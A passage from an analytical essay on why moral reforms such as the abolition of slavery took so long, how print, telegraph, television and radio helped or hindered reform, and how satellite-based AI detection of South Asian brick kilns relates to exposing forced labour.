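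She could also retreat to the narrower claim that sympathy can win protections when the powerful have little to lose, but contention is necessary when they have a lot to lose. The treatment of animals fits this claim fairly well, because the law protects pets much better than it protects chickens on factory farms. British abolition fits it badly, because the campaign against the slave trade was expensive and, as Tam points out, the enslaved did not take part in it equally or directly. Contention is easier to find in the later campaign against slavery itself. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose up at Christmas 1831, and Parliament passed the emancipation act less than two years later.

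### How the American South came to defend slavery

In the years after the American Revolution, Southern leaders often called slavery a necessary evil, admitting that it was wrong or at least that it could not last. *Reconstructing Racism* (Grynaviski and Munger 2017) traces how their successors came to call slavery a positive good.

The turning point was arguably a debate in Virginia after Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831. The legislator Thomas J. Randolph proposed sending all slaves born in the state after 1840 to Africa. Many newspapers and legislators supported him, as did the governor, who owned slaves himself. The plan failed, and the state senate then rejected a measure, which the lower house had approved, to pay for deporting slaves whose owners wished to free them. Randolph's supporters acted mostly out of fear of another revolt, and deportation would have been a poor remedy for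 the wrong done to the slaves. Even so, white Virginians could still argue in public about ending slavery, and within five years hardly any Southern politician did so.

Thomas Dew published a defence of slavery in 1832 in reply to the Virginia reformers. In 1835 a series of articles in the *Charleston Mercury* claimed that Christianity required racial slavery, and two years later William Harper read his defence of slavery to a learned society in South Carolina. Grynaviski and Munger think that racism served two purposes for slave owners. It protected their property in law, and it let them explain, to themselves and to outsiders, how a good person could own slaves. The owners would not have needed that explanation if they had felt no force in the criticism. They had heard the argument and responded by building a better defence, the opposite of what the moral-insight account predicts.

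Sceptics may wonder whether slaveholders' earlier doubts about slavery were sincere, since few owners freed anyone. Grynaviski and Munger (2014), in *Did southerners favor slavery?*, test this with slave prices at the New Orleans auctions between 1805 and 1860. They argue that Whig politicians looking for a campaign issue changed the rhetoric in the mid-1830s by linking antislavery opinion to abolitionists who stirred up slave revolts. On their account, some planters had believed until then that abolition might come one day, but that worry largely went away afterwards.

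Such a change in belief should show up in prices, because a buyer pays for years of future labour, which abolition without compensation would cut short. Suppose a buyer discounts future income by 10% a year, to cover interest and the risk that the slave dies. If he also sees a 2% chance of abolition each year, he should pay about 8.3 times the yearly income from the slave, which is 1 divided by 0.12. If he stops worrying about abolition, he should pay 10 times the yearly income, or 20% more. These numbers are invented to illustrate how even a small fear of abolition could lower prices noticeably. Grynaviski and Munger later cite the auction study on what this certainty was worth to owners. But cotton prices also climbed steeply in the mid-1830s and collapsed after the financial panic of 1837. Because they affected slave prices too, the effect of beliefs about abolition is hard to isolate.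 *Betting on Secession* offers better evidence that the auctions responded to politics. It found that New Orleans slave prices fell by roughly a third from their 1860 peak as Southerners grew pessimistic about war. Prices can reflect what owners expected to happen without showing whether they thought slavery was right.

About three quarters of Southern white men owned no slaves, and most of them supported slavery anyway, which is awkward for the interest explanation. To measure how far that support depended on profit, Masera and Rosenberg (2020), in *Tell Me What You Grow, and I'll Tell You What You Think*, scored each Southern county by how well its land suited cotton compared with wheat, which farmers usually grew without slaves. As settlers moved west between 1810 and 1860, they opened up much better cotton land, so older counties fell in the ranking even though their own land had not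 changed, and slaves became more valuable elsewhere. Local opinion can't have caused that fall, so Masera and Rosenberg could follow the same county over time and see whether its politics changed as slavery became less profitable there.

In the median county, the decline reduced the share of slaves in the population by 11 to 15 percentage points. Support for slavery, measured by how the area's representatives voted in Congress, fell by 10 to 15 points. These counties were also more likely to vote against secession, according to the abstract of *Tell Me What You Grow*. The researchers also counted words about slavery in 90,000 issues of 282 newspapers. As slavery became less profitable, proslavery papers wrote about it less and papers with other loyalties wrote about it more.

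Some of the political change happened because slaveholders moved away. To estimate how much, Masera and Rosenberg looked at presidential elections between 1830 and 1840, when the Democrats were the more proslavery party. A given fall in the ranking cut the Democratic vote by 36.4 points. Even if every slaveholding household that left had voted Democratic, their departure could account for at most 11.7 points, about a third of the drop. The rest must have come from people who stayed and changed their votes, or from others who moved. Votes for the Democrats are a crude measure of support for slavery, since people also voted for them because of issues such as banks and tariffs.

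Rosenberg's *Identity Politics* attributes the remainder to elite capture, in which rich planters used their economic weight to control local politics. White labourers earned higher wages in plantation counties and risked their security if they turned against the planters, who also influenced the newspapers. When poor whites moved west, those ties broke and their support for slavery declined. AAIHS's *Race, Economics, and the Persistence of Slavery*, a review of a book by the historian Keri Leigh Merritt, describes how planters tried to keep working-class whites from siding with Northern abolitionists and treated travelling pedlars as a security risk. This suggests that planters worried about what poor whites might hear. If that is right, the planters' interests produced some of the ignorance, and better information would have had to get past their influence over the press.

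Interest does not fully explain Southern attitudes, however. Southern representatives took the proslavery side in about 72% of the votes that Masera and Rosenberg studied, so a fall of 10 to 15 percentage points from that average would still leave a majority in favour. Racial hatred also outlasted the profits from slavery. In later work with the economist Walker, they found that Southern communities whose men saw more fighting in the Civil War gave more support to segregationist candidates afterwards and committed more lynchings. The size of this effect did not depend on how many slaves or large planters the area had had. Battles that involved black troops had an effect eight times as large as that of battles between white soldiers only. Black soldiers may have convinced some white Northerners that former slaves deserved freedom, as Anderson argues, but their service seems to have hardened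 racial attitudes in the communities that fought against them.

### What ending the trade cost Britain

If interest alone explained moral errors, Britain would have kept trading slaves as long as the trade paid. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the trade had stopped paying, because the sugar islands were in decline and abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that historians now regard this thesis as discredited. British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising when Parliament banned the trade.

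Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died, mainly of disease while serving off West Africa. British patrols that stopped foreign ships led to a long quarrel with France and a war scare with the United States. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

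The 1.78% figure is less solid than it looks. The items behind it add up to 1.95%, and the difference equals the item for lost exports to West Africa, perhaps because Kaufmann and Pape had already counted those goods as part of the slave trade. More importantly, only a small part of the total is government spending. Naval, legal and diplomatic work cost 0.05% of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners cost 0.09%. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, chiefly the slave trade itself (0.55%) and exports to the West Indies (0.54%), and nobody can observe how much of that business Britain would otherwise have kept. The direct spending was less than the 0.23% of national income that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. Still, the businesses that lost out were real and influential, and their defeat is hard to explain by interest alone.

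Members of Parliament tried more than once to end the naval patrols against the slave trade, which at their peak took up over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on those attempts and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Britain had by then given up its own slave trade, so its planters also had a reason to want foreign planters cut off from new slaves. But Kaufmann and Pape point out that when Britain began to press other countries hard, in the late 1830s, cutting the supply of slaves would mainly have raised the price of sugar, which almost everyone in Britain bought.

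Moral conviction did change policy, but Kaufmann and Pape trace it mainly to Protestant Dissenters rather than to a general concern for humanity. The Dissenters wanted to root out corruption in English society and saw the slave trade as one part of it. Their conviction alone was not enough. At several points they won because the balance between the main political factions forced one of them to take up the cause in exchange for support, which Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll".

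The slave owners also lost slowly and on favourable terms. The organised campaign began in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed the law to end slavery in 1833, when it promised the owners £20 million, about 5% of the country's yearly output, for more than 800,000 slaves, who received nothing. Interest is a poor explanation of why slavery ended in the British empire, but a much better one of how long it took and who got paid.

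### Why unease took so long to become action

Brown thinks historians have been too quick to assume that people act on their values. People who learned about the slave trade were often horrified and then went about their day. He compares them to people today who eat meat knowing that it involves cruelty. On this view, people could see that slavery was wrong and still regard it as the way the world works.

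Brown says a conspiracy of silence protected slavery because it benefited everyone in the British Empire except the enslaved. The American Revolution broke that silence by dividing the political elite. The trade was then at its height, so critics were not attacking a practice already in decline. According to 80,000 Hours's summary of his view, people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but only one lasting campaign against it ever developed.

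Brown does give new ideas some credit, more than he did in *Moral Capital*. For centuries, lawyers had justified slavery as a merciful alternative to killing prisoners taken in a just war, and the Holy Office's 1686 ruling had left that exception in place. By the mid-eighteenth century, critics treated that justification as a convenient fiction. People also came to value strong feeling as a guide to conduct, whereas earlier generations had seen emotion as something to control. These changes deepened an existing dislike of slavery and are the best evidence here for the moral-insight version of the information explanation.

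Even so, someone had to organise the abolitionist campaign, and the Quakers could because they had no fixed theology and gave dissenters more room than other churches did. Refusing to own slaves also became a way for them to set themselves apart. Clarkson, who was 27 when the campaign began, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown says that almost every abolitionist cared about some other purpose at least as much as abolition, and he does not think this made them insincere. But he also says that none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted.

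Tam thinks the main obstacle in Britain was loyalty to a shared idea of national honour, rather than interest or moral error. In her account, the public went along with the slave trade out of this loyalty, regarding it as a necessary evil that kept the nation prosperous, and the abolitionists succeeded by persuading Britons that honour required them to stop. This explains why people with no money in the trade would tolerate it. But the explanation is harder to separate from interest than Tam suggests, because the merchants and planters who profited had good reason to encourage the idea that national honour and prosperity depended on them. If she is right, evidence of suffering would have done little good until someone could connect it to how Britons already wanted to see themselves.

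### An argument that Bentham kept to himself

Sometimes a person recognizes a moral error but doesn't say so publicly. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, then a capital crime in England. He examined its supposed harms, such as a fall in population and damage to marriage, and found nothing that could justify the penalty. He never published the essay because he feared for his reputation and his other reforms. He also told colleagues that he left women out of his case for the vote only because ridicule would ruin the chance of winning it for all men.

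Parliament abolished the death penalty for sodomy in 1861. In 1957 a government committee recommended decriminalising private homosexual acts between consenting adults, and in 1967 Parliament did so for men aged 21 and over in England and Wales. Bentham's essay against punishing sodomy was first published in 1978, nearly two centuries after he wrote it and eleven years after the reform. Others could have checked his reasons if the essay had been published earlier.

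Publishing Bentham's argument might not have helped. The Germantown petitioners put theirs to the people in charge, without apparent effect, and France dropped sodomy from its criminal code in 1791 without Bentham's help. But fear silenced many others too, which made hostile opinion look more nearly unanimous than it was. Cushing, interviewing Anderson, recalled that Lewis Powell, an American Supreme Court justice who ruled on a gay rights case, told his most trusted clerk that he didn't know any gay people. The clerk was gay and had never told him. Anderson thinks the decision of many gay people to come out was critical to the rapid change in opinion that followed, because their families and colleagues already knew and trusted them. Powell lacked a relevant fact because the people who could have told him had good reason to be afraid.

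### Where the time went

The law that ended slavery in the British empire came 145 years after the Germantown petition of 1688. Dividing that period into stages gives a rough idea of how much time better information could have saved. Detection took up none of the 145 years, because some people had already recognized slavery as wrong by 1688, and earlier still in Spain, Portugal and Rome.

| Stage | Rough dates | What caused the delay | Could better information have shortened it? |
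|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone gives checkable reasons against the practice | Complete by 1688 | Slavery seemed normal, and few people questioned it | Perhaps, before 1688 |
| Hearing: the argument reaches a wide public | 1688 to about 1750 | Critics were few and scattered, and institutions set their arguments aside | Yes, more than any later stage |
| Persuasion: enough people decide that they must act | About 1750 to 1787 | Habit, silence, national loyalty and a wish not to know | In part |
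| Defeat of opponents: the law changes and the state enforces it | 1787 to 1833 | Planters and merchants resisted | Only a little |

The boundaries between the stages are a matter of judgement. Nobody can say exactly when most Britons came to dislike slavery, and campaigners were still persuading people long after 1787. Moving the first boundary by twenty years in either direction would change the length of the stages but not their order.

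The hearing stage lasted about sixty years, and lack of information plainly explains some of that time, but not all of it. When the Germantown Quakers wrote their petition, they had probably never heard that the Holy Office had condemned much of the slave trade two years earlier. Cheaper copying, translation and search could have put such critics in touch with one another and kept their arguments in circulation. But three Quaker meetings read the petition and declined to rule on it, and the cardinals who heard Mendonça could not make kings obey.

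Campaigners would have persuaded people faster if evidence like the *Brookes* diagram and testimony about conditions on slave ships had been available earlier. It is hard to tell how much faster, because Brown thinks the political crisis of the 1770s and 1780s made the movement possible, and no evidence could have produced that crisis.

The last stage was mostly a contest of power, though better forecasting might have prevented one of the abolitionists' mistakes. According to Brown, they expected slavery to decline steadily once the trade ended, and it didn't. Activists waited about ten years before pressing for the existing slaves to be freed. They then tried a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, attempts to make slavery milder, and gradual emancipation, before demanding immediate emancipation. An accurate forecast in 1807 might have saved them some of those 26 years. But Parliament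 would probably have rejected a bill to free the slaves in 1807, so the campaigners would still have had to win over or outvote the planters' supporters.

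## Did earlier information technologies speed moral reform?

If recording and sending information had been cheaper, critics of slavery might have reached a wide public sooner. Several later inventions did make it much cheaper, so their history is a partial test of the hope that AI will speed moral reform. An invention can help reformers by making harm easier to document, carrying testimony further, or letting scattered people act together. It's hard to tell whether any of these inventions did so, because new media and new movements tend to grow in the same busy towns. A few economists and political scientists have found ways around that problem, but the best-known case has not been checked in this way.

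### Print and the British campaign

Printing was more than three centuries old when the British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, so the press alone can't explain the timing. Access to it mattered more. Philadelphia Quakers had to submit their writings to a committee, the Overseers of the Press, before publication. In 1738 Benjamin Lay bypassed the committee and took his attack on slaveholding Quakers to Benjamin Franklin, who printed it. The Yearly Meeting publicly disowned the book. In 1754 the overseers approved a milder tract by John Woolman, and over the next few years the Yearly Meeting turned against slaveholding. The argument against slaveholding had hardly changed since 1688, but by the 1750s fewer of the leading Quakers owned slaves.

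The British campaigners faced no such committee. The law that required printers to get a licence had lapsed in 1695, and many towns had a newspaper. But the campaigners lacked evidence, so in 1787 Thomas Clarkson went to Bristol and Liverpool, where he questioned sailors and ships' surgeons and bought handcuffs, thumbscrews and a device for forcing open the mouths of captives who refused to eat. He also copied muster rolls, the official lists of each ship's crew and what became of every man. Defenders of the slave trade said it trained seamen for the navy, but the rolls showed that it killed sailors at a far higher rate than other trades did, which could matter even to members of Parliament who cared little about Africans.

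The *Brookes* diagram also began with an official record. A naval captain measured the ship for the government in 1788, and abolitionists in Plymouth then drew captives to scale on the plan of its decks. They drew 454 people, the most that a new law let the ship carry, although it had carried more than 600 on an earlier voyage. The picture therefore understated the crowding, so the trade's defenders had little to correct. The London committee printed thousands of copies.

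Print also helped towns act together. Campaigners in Manchester paid for newspaper advertisements that urged other places to petition Parliament at the same time. In 1788 Parliament received more than 100 petitions against the slave trade, with at least 60,000 signatures. In 1792 it received 519, with about 390,000 signatures. Britain had about ten million people, and the organisers mostly asked men to sign, so about one adult man in seven may have signed in 1792.

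In April 1792 the House of Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the slave trade, but only gradually, and later set 1796 as the end date. The House of Lords postponed the question. Then Britain went to war with revolutionary France, the slave uprising in the French colony of Saint-Domingue frightened planters and politicians, and mass petitioning began to look like sedition. The London committee stopped meeting for several years after 1797. Parliament finally banned the trade in 1807, under a government that included some of its leading opponents and after much less petitioning than in 1792. SlaveVoyages' estimates imply that British ships carried roughly half a million enslaved people in the fifteen years between the 1792 vote and the ban.

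So the law changed slowly even though information spread fast, which fits Brown's view that conviction alone was not enough. He told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slave-trading society that simply decided it had had enough. The petitions may still have mattered in 1807, because ministers knew that a large public would welcome the ban, though nobody can test what would have happened without them.

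The Netherlands is the most useful comparison. The Dutch had high literacy and a large book trade, but the historian Seymour Drescher has pointed out that they never produced a mass movement against slavery. They gave up their slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. A flourishing press wasn't enough to create such a movement, though the British campaign is hard to imagine without one.

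### Railways, telegraphs and the Temperance Crusade

In December 1873 women in Fredonia, New York, began protesting against the sale of alcohol in their town. By the following July, nearly 150,000 women in 802 towns across 29 states had held meetings, sent petitions or marched on saloons. Women could then vote only in Wyoming and Utah. In *Information Networks and Collective Action*, García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim (2022) asked how much the railway and the telegraph helped spread this movement, the Women's Temperance Crusade.

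Neighbouring towns might have protested one after another simply because they had similar saloons and preachers. To address this, the three economists used 471 train accidents listed in a trade journal. They assumed that each accident cut the lines within 50 kilometres for a week, and checked whether a town was less likely to protest when an accident had cut it off from protesting neighbours. The accidents had nothing to do with temperance, so they interrupted the news more or less at random.

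One extra protest in a neighbouring town on the railway made a town about six times as likely to protest soon afterwards. Only about 0.3% of towns took any action in any five days, so the chance rose to about 2%. The estimated effect of news by telegraph was more than four times as large. After a protest nearby, the chance that a town would hold its own within two weeks was 10 percentage points higher if it had both a railway and a telegraph than if it had only one. An account by Eliza Stewart, one of the leaders, shows why. At noon one day she received a telegram begging her to come at once to Bucyrus, where the mayor was siding with the liquor sellers, and she caught the one o'clock train.

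The economists assume that each accident blocked the line for a week, because the journal didn't record how long the blockages lasted. Their results do hold up when they vary the area they treat as cut off. A simple correlation also gives a railway effect only about a tenth as large as their method does. García-Jimeno and colleagues say this is because a town that has just protested rarely protests again straight away, which lowers the simple estimate.

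Fast news may sometimes discourage people too. In the main estimates, telegraph news that was several days older made a protest slightly less likely, possibly because later reports showed women that nearby saloons were still open. The effect disappears when the researchers divide time into three-day periods, so it may be noise.

The telegraph sped up the temperance crusade's protests, but they achieved little at first. Few saloons stayed shut, and in Ohio, where the crusade was strongest, the Democrats, who opposed temperance, made large gains in the 1874 elections. The crusade's most lasting result was the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which helped win both national Prohibition and votes for women more than forty years later. The United States repealed Prohibition in 1933. If Prohibition was a premature reform, made before anyone understood its effects, then quick communication helped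 bring about a premature reform as well as women's suffrage.

### Civil rights on the front page and the evening news

In December 1962 about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on black demonstrators, 48% did. Civil rights organisers often marched in the morning so that film could be flown to New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma for the voting-rights marches partly because it was close to the television stations in Montgomery.

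The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated how black-led protests changed votes in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties further away. Local media might cover a protest within roughly that distance. In counties that were at least 90% white, nonviolent protest nearby raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

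Unrest might have broken out in places already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow also used rainfall to predict where violence occurred. People protested less where it rained in the week after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. With this method, he estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote in these mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain before the murder, or later in April when the streets were calmer, made no measurable difference.

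Wasow traced the influence of protest through the press using about 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers. Nonviolent protest on one day predicted headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights on the next, and violent protest tended to come before talk of riots. But he had no record of what people in each county read or watched, so the link from coverage to votes is an inference. The Democratic vote share is also only a stand-in for support for civil rights. Still, the findings are consistent with the idea that publicity could help or harm the cause, depending on the events being reported.

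In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research*, Wasow compares two pieces of testimony, Darnella Frazier's 2020 video of the police killing of George Floyd and the 1955 photographs of Emmett Till's mutilated body, which his mother, Mamie Till, insisted be published after his lynching. "You have to make people sit with something really uncomfortable," Wasow says. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, nine years after the photographs appeared.

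### Cable television in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) surveyed the same people in rural India over three years, while cable television reached some of their villages and not others. Where cable arrived, women became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also gained more say in their households and had fewer children. Much of what they watched was entertainment, including serials about women in cities. On this reading, television showed villagers another way of living, a second-hand version of what Anderson calls an experiment in living.

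Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All you need is cable TV?*, reran Jensen and Oster's analysis with the original data and code and got most of the same results, but found no effect on uneducated women. The effects on tolerance of violence and on women's autonomy shrank when they built the attitude indices differently. They also found errors in the school enrolment figures and doubted that the sample was large enough. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog accused them of "running fast and loose" with an index of six questions about beating. It argued that Jensen and Oster had no reason to search the individual questions for results, because they had reported strong results for the whole index.

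That is a fair defence against suspicion of cherry-picking, but it doesn't explain the missing effect on uneducated women. They presumably had the fewest other ways to learn about life elsewhere, so if information caused the change, they should have gained the most. A small sample can hide a real effect, so the question remains open. Some of the change in attitudes may also have been a change in what women thought an interviewer wanted to hear, though the fall in births is harder to explain that way.

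### Photographs from the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his own possession from 1885. His agents and the companies he favoured took hostages, burned villages and killed people to force villagers to gather wild rubber. In 1890 George Washington Williams, a black American historian who had travelled there, published an open letter accusing the king, but it had little effect. In 1904 the missionary Alice Seeley Harris photographed a man named Nsala looking at the severed hand and foot of his small daughter, whom a rubber company's guards had killed. The campaigner E. D. Morel published her photographs, and Harris and her husband showed them as lantern slides in Britain and the United States. Mark Twain wrote a satire in which Leopold complains that the Kodak is the one witness he has never been able to bribe. In 1908 the king had to hand the Congo over to the Belgian state.

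Fourteen years passed between Williams's letter and Harris's photograph, and only four between the photograph and the handover. The camera was only one possible cause of the faster change. The British consul, Roger Casement, published a damning official report in the same year that Harris took the picture, and Leopold's own commission of inquiry confirmed much of it. Morel had also built an organisation, with money from Liverpool merchants who resented Leopold's monopolies. The photographs surely made the reports harder to dismiss, and they gave a distant public direct evidence of the abuse, as Clarkson's shackles had for visitors who could handle them. It is unclear how many years the photographs saved, and forced labour continued under Belgian rule.

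### The same media in other hands

Steam-powered presses and the post gave American abolitionists a cheap way to reach white Southerners. In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society posted more than 100,000 newspapers and pamphlets, many of them to Southern ministers and officials who had not asked for them. In July a mob broke into the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, took the abolitionist mail and burned it before a crowd. The postmaster general, Amos Kendall, told local postmasters he would not make them deliver such material. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban it from the Southern mails. Congress refused and in 1836 forbade postmasters to withhold mail, but many in the South continued to do so.

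The House of Representatives also suppressed petitions. From 1836 to 1844, under a "gag rule", it set aside every petition about slavery without discussion. The British campaign's methods had worked, slowly, in a country whose Parliament had to receive petitions. But the suppression won the abolitionists some allies among Northern whites who cared little about slaves but resented interference with the post and with their own right to petition.

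After the Civil War, Southern newspapers printed the phrase "white supremacy" more often. *The Unintended Consequences of Emancipation* counts the newspaper pages containing it between 1800 and 1920, and finds that the increase was greatest in counties where slaves had made up a larger share of the population. On average, about 1.2 pages in every hundred contained the phrase. The increase after abolition was about 0.5 pages per hundred larger in a county where the share of slaves had been 2.7 times as high as in another. This difference appeared in the decade after the war and shrank in the next. The paper attributes it mainly to competition for work between freed people and white labourers.

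Counting phrases can't distinguish an editor who preached white supremacy from one who denounced it, or show what readers came to believe. The estimates also cover only between 220 and 618 of the 1,403 counties in the full dataset. But the pattern makes it hard to believe that a free press helps the people whom a reform has just freed. Black journalists in the South had a press too, but white Southerners could suppress it. In 1892 a mob wrecked the Memphis office of Ida B. Wells, who had been writing against lynching, and she had to continue her work from the North.

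German radio comes closest to a clean test of how control of a medium matters, because the Nazis took over the same transmitters the Weimar government had used. The economist Maja Adena and her colleagues compared places with good and bad reception, which depended largely on terrain and distance to a transmitter. Before 1933 the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear it. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, state radio campaigned for him, and good reception was associated with more Nazi votes in the March election. Later broadcasts brought in party members and increased denunciations of Jews. The propaganda was most effective where antisemitism had a long history and backfired where antisemitism had been weak.

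In Rwanda, extremists close to the government set up a private radio station, RTLM, in 1993, and during the genocide of 1994 its presenters urged listeners to kill Tutsi. Because hills blocked the signal in some villages, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott could compare villages with and without reception. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the broadcasts. He estimated that the station caused more of the militia killing by drawing in neighbouring villages than by reaching listeners directly, much as the temperance protests had spread from town to town. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators and thought that pressure from people they knew mattered much more than the radio. The two findings are compatible if the broadcasts reached the people who then pressured others.

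### Control of the medium and the power to act

| Case | Who decided what people received | What the audience could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| British abolition, 1787–1807 | Many printers, editors and local committees | Sign petitions and give up sugar, though few could vote |
| Temperance Crusade, 1873–74 | Local newspapers, over one company's wires | Protest at a saloon in their own town |
| Civil rights protest, 1960s | National broadcasters and newspapers | Vote and put pressure on Congress |
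| Cable in Indian villages, 2000s | Commercial broadcasters | Change how their own household lived |
| Congo photographs, from 1904 | Missionaries and campaigners | Press their own governments to confront Leopold |
| Abolitionist mail, 1835 | Southern postmasters and mobs | Very little, since open dissent was dangerous |
| German radio after January 1933 | The Nazi government | Join in, or keep quiet |
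| RTLM in Rwanda, 1994 | Extremists allied with the government | Join in, at less risk than refusing |

Who controls the medium explains a lot here. The German case is the strongest evidence, since the hills and transmitters stayed where they were while the message reversed. But spreading control among many owners doesn't guarantee reform. Hundreds of separate Southern newspapers leaned the same way because their owners and most of their paying readers were white and stood to lose from black equality. The audience's existing views also matter. Temperance news moved women who already had a grievance, and Nazi radio failed where listeners had little hatred to build on. This suggests that cheaper communication mainly speeds up what a large group is already half willing to do.

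The evidence also stops short of measuring reform. The crusade study counted protests, and Wasow counted votes. Of the studies of movements for change, only the disputed Indian one tracked the conduct a reform would aim to change. No one has shown with a comparable design that a new medium ended a wrong some number of years sooner, and the reply to the traditionalists needs that evidence.

How far these cases apply to AI depends on its use, but they apply fairly directly to reach and coordination. If AI translates testimony, searches archives and puts scattered critics in touch, the telegraph is a reasonable guide, and it suggests a real but modest gain. The telegraph also shows the risk of concentrated ownership. García-Jimeno and colleagues report that Western Union held more than 90% of the American telegraph market in the 1870s. It agreed to transmit only the reports of papers in the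 Associated Press, which in return used no other company's wires. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a decision by one of them about which complaints its system should treat as serious would affect all its users at once. Models that anyone can download and run would spread control more widely, as printing did, but people like the Charleston mob could use them too.

Older media are a poor guide to whether AI could find moral wrongs, because people chose what those media recorded or sent. Clarkson decided what to look for in Liverpool, Harris decided where to point her camera, and telegraph operators sent whatever messages people gave them. An AI system that summarises a million complaints has to choose which ones matter, so any bias it has affects which wrongs it reports.

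Twain's joke about the Kodak worked because convincing photographs were hard to fake. Image generators have made faking them easy, and a modern Leopold could say that a computer had made the photograph of Nsala. Reformers would then need a record like the muster rolls Clarkson used, which someone outside the campaign had kept and an opponent could check.

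## Can AI uncover hidden harm sooner, and does exposure end it?

The people who profit from the harm can't edit satellite images, just as they couldn't edit the muster rolls that Clarkson copied. For about a decade, researchers have used these images to search for forced labour at brick kilns in South Asia. *Online labor trafficking and machine learning*, a 2026 review, defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and did not offer to do voluntarily. Nearly every government forbids it, so a kiln owner who holds a family against its will is breaking the law.

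The current official estimate, from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, is that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. The human rights group Walk Free produced the report with two United Nations agencies, the International Labour Organization and the International Organization for Migration. Another 22 million people were in forced marriages, bringing the total in "modern slavery" to 49.6 million. The forced labour figure draws on surveys in 68 countries, so it relies heavily on extrapolation. It is 2.7 million higher than the 2016 estimate, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million*, though population growth explains part of the rise. Walk Free's *Global findings* still gives the 2021 total, so there is no newer official count to show whether recent monitoring has reduced it.

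### How a detector finds a kiln

Many kilns depend on workers in debt. A recruiter gives a poor family a cash advance, and the family has to work it off on terms the kiln's managers control. In Bangladesh, according to *Productivity gains and work conditions in coercive labor markets*, recruiters often hire from their own home communities and then supervise the work on site.

Governments have poor records of where the kilns are, because ground surveys are slow and expensive. In 2018 the Rights Lab, a research group on modern slavery, estimated that there were 55,387. University of Nottingham's *Using satellite images to tackle modern slavery across South Asia's 'Brick Belt'* (2018) calls this the first accurate estimate. The team combined a sample of the region with help from volunteers, according to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research.

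*SentinelKilnDB*, a dataset that researchers released in 2025, lists 62,671 kilns in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan. The Sustainability Lab, the Indian group behind it, worked as follows:

1. The group took free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel covers a square of ground ten metres across, and a typical kiln fills about 30 pixels.
2. For labelled examples, it began with 30,638 kilns that it had already located in five Indian states using other satellite images.
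3. It trained a neural network on these examples to draw a box around each kiln in an image and say which of three types it was.
4. It ran the network over new regions, and people compared every proposed kiln with separate images and threw out the mistakes.
5. It added the confirmed kilns to the examples and trained the network again, going through the cycle four times.

The checking took 208 hours, or about twelve seconds for each kiln on the final map.

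People have to check the results because kilns are rare. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a kiln, and a detector catches 90% of the kilns but wrongly flags 1% of the other images. In a million images it would flag 900 real kilns and 9,990 fields, roofs and factories, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. Real detectors have the same problem. *Brick Kiln Dataset for Pakistan’s IGP Region Using AI* (2024) reports that a first pass in Pakistan found 20,000 possible kilns, of which high-resolution images confirmed only about 11,000.

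Checking the flagged sites can't reveal kilns that the network missed. The Sustainability Lab takes the 0.94 correlation between its district counts in Uttar Pradesh and an official survey as confirmation that the map is complete, but the correlation would be just as high if the network had missed a third of the kilns in every district. The map shows 6,903 kilns in Bangladesh, while *Productivity gains and work conditions in coercive labor markets* puts the number of one type alone at almost 8,000. Unless many have closed, the map misses at least an eighth of them.

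More general AI models don't necessarily do better. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of finding kilns in and around five cities, from Kabul to Gazipur in Bangladesh. The F1 score it used combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of kilns found, and has a maximum of 1. The best model, which took account of each site's surroundings, scored 0.79. A general image model given only a written description of a kiln and a small calibration set scored between 0.45 and 0.53. Random guessing would score about the same if half the images showed kilns.

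Published counts of India's brick kilns still differ widely. *For the first time, brick kilns across India mapped to track pollution* (Bajwa, 2026) reports on new maps covering 2019 to 2025 and puts the total at more than a million. The Sustainability Lab found 42,982 in nine states. The total of more than a million is hard to believe, because Uttar Pradesh has more kilns than any other state and its official survey counted 19,671.

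None of these is a count of forced labourers. OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory, acknowledges in its entry on the Nottingham work that satellite data cannot distinguish a free worker from an enslaved one. Most of the newer maps were built to control pollution. *Space to Policy* (2024) uses kiln locations to monitor compliance with regulations automatically. That works well for a rule about how close a kiln may be to homes, because an image can prove the breach. To prove bondage, someone has to visit the kiln and talk to the workers without the owner listening.

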